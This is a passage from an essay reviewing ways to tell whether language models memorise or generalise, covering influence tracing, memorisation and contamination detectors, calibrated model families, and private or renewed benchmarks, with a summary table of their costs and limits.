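Dense coverage can leave gaps that a better curve wouldn't reveal. Suppose one query in 100,000 concerns a type of loom missing from the training data. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of these. If the model gets nearly all of them wrong, the risk of failure won't rise gradually across familiar queries, so no curve fitted to familiar queries can predict the failures. The method therefore seems better suited to behaviour that might appear across many kinds of query, such as giving dangerous instructions, than to a sharply bounded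 gap in the model's abilities.

### Looking for signs of memorisation

Another approach is to trace a correct answer back to the training data that influenced it. Ruis and colleagues did this with influence functions, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that the accuracy of such tracing varies widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the relevant pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent, and in one analysis 66 per cent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France. Tracing can suggest where an answer came from, but its accuracy is too uneven to establish that a model used a general procedure.

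In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) score each word or number in a model's written reasoning. They take the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability at that point and count how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data. The score is the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts, so it is high when both rank the tokens in a similar order. They also score associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer.

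In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit pitanga appears in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score for the words just before the error was 0.81, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data. Across the tasks, this short-range association had the highest of the three scores for up to 67 per cent of the wrong tokens. But one score is always the highest, so this doesn't prove that the association caused the mistake. A model could also miscount and happen to write a common number.

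Li and colleagues needed a model with open, searchable training data, so they used OLMo 2. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.0 to 25.6 per cent when the problems used longer numbers, decimals or base two. These changes made the problems harder as well as rarer, so the test has the same weakness as the distance-graded tests. Denser coverage would make the scores less useful, because the most common continuation on a well-covered task is usually right, and a model that remembers it will usually give the same answer as one that works it out.

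Detectors can also mistake ordinary language for memory. A model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may never have memorised that sentence, since the name is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, therefore compare the probability of an ending $s$ after its original beginning $p$ with its average probability after many other beginnings:

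$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the model has stored this particular pair. In the largest models tested, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised were merely common text. To check the ratio, the researchers retrained a small model 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time. The correlation between the ratio and the true effect of removal was 0.71, which is good but leaves room for many individual errors. The correction matters less to the coverage claim than it might seem, because a model can stay close to common patterns without storing any text word for word.

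A method called CoDeC comes closer to measuring coverage itself. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) measure how confidently a model predicts an item from a dataset, then measure again with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The added item usually raises the model's confidence if the dataset is new to it, but if the model has trained on the dataset, the added item helps little and can disrupt what the model memorised. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which confidence falls.

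Zawalski and colleagues' contamination test separated training sets from unseen ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.9 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50, while three older methods scored between 75.7 and 89.6. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its training data. After a model had trained on some MMLU questions, its contamination score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. The score can also be high after training on synthetic material of the same kind, which developers can use to cover a test without copying it. Zawalski and colleagues think that, of two models with equal benchmark results, the one with the lower contamination score should generalise better. However, a high score shows that the model is familiar with a kind of text, and a model with general competence may have seen that kind of text too. If developers covered nearly everything, most ordinary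 datasets might look contaminated.

To check detectors, researchers need models whose degree of memorisation they know. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, produce families of models that differ only in a setting $\alpha$. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{sharpened}},$$

where the second term puts extra pressure on the model to predict its training text confidently. They added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data. As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy on those questions rose for every combination of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same. A memorisation detector that works should therefore give higher readings as $\alpha$ increases. Zhang and Emami don't offer their method as a detector, and they point out that $\alpha$ only adds to whatever memorisation ordinary training already causes.

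It also can't calibrate a test for the gap, because all the models in a family do about equally well on unseen questions. Calibration would take models that match on familiar tasks and differ by a known amount on unfamiliar ones. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues come close, since the number of training rules largely determined which method they learned, but they only handled simple equations. Inspecting neurons, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic, gives more direct evidence about the method a model uses, but it requires the weights and a lot of work for each type of problem. It would be hard to extend to a task like advising on a lease.

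### Private and renewed tests

A test loses value once it is public because developers can train on its questions, on reworded copies, or on new questions of the same type. Even honest repairs make a test less useful. If a developer fixes every mistake that it reveals, the next score shows how well the repairs worked but is weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has looked for.

Keeping test questions private stops a developer from copying them, as long as it can't store the questions when outsiders send them to its model. The developer can still generate similar tasks, which the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its first two tests. People who can't see the questions also have to trust that they are correct and fair.

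A private test can become less reliable even if no question leaks. Suppose it has 100 questions, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model that would each get 70 per cent right on average. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 4.6 points either way. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 versions will score about 79 per cent, and a developer who publishes only that result will appear to have made progress. The organisers can limit this effect by restricting the number of submissions.

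Writing new questions after a model's training ends ensures that it hasn't trained on those questions, but this doesn't help if they are of a familiar type. Practice on some murder mysteries also raised Olmo 3's score on unseen ones, so a new set every month would have shown the same inflated score. The organisers would also have to change the type of task, as ARC-AGI-3 did. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes another attempt, in which AI systems that plan and interpret experiments are tested in invented universes. The laws of these universes can't be in the training data in advance, although a developer could later generate practice universes.

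Each new type of task makes scores harder to compare over time, and the organisers have to measure human performance again. A model that succeeds on one new type may also still fail on the next.

The most practical way to test a finished commercial model is probably to combine a private set of new tasks with a search for failures, since neither requires the training data. Retraining gives better evidence about causes, but usually only the developer can do it at full scale. The table's ratings of cost and resistance are rough judgements.

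| Test | Access needed | Cost | Resistance to being trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing examples and retraining | Training data and control of training | Very high for large models | High, if no close relatives remain |
| Training only on text before a date | Dated text and control of training | Very high | High, if no later text leaks in |
| Searching for failures | Many queries, ideally with the model's probabilities | Moderate to high | High, because the search can adapt to each repair |
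| Extrapolating from near misses | Token probabilities or many sampled answers | Low | Low for isolated gaps that the sample misses |
| Tracing answers to documents | Weights and training data | High | Low where many documents support the same answer |
| Memorisation detectors | Token probabilities, sometimes searchable training data | Low to moderate | Low, because dense coverage makes most text familiar |
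| Control benchmarks | Answers only | Low | Low once developers train for both tests |
| Distance-graded tests | Answers and an estimate of what the training data contain | Low to moderate | Moderate, until developers add the rare cases |
| New environments such as ARC-AGI-3 | The ability to let the model act | High, mainly for design and human testing | High at first, lower once examples are public |
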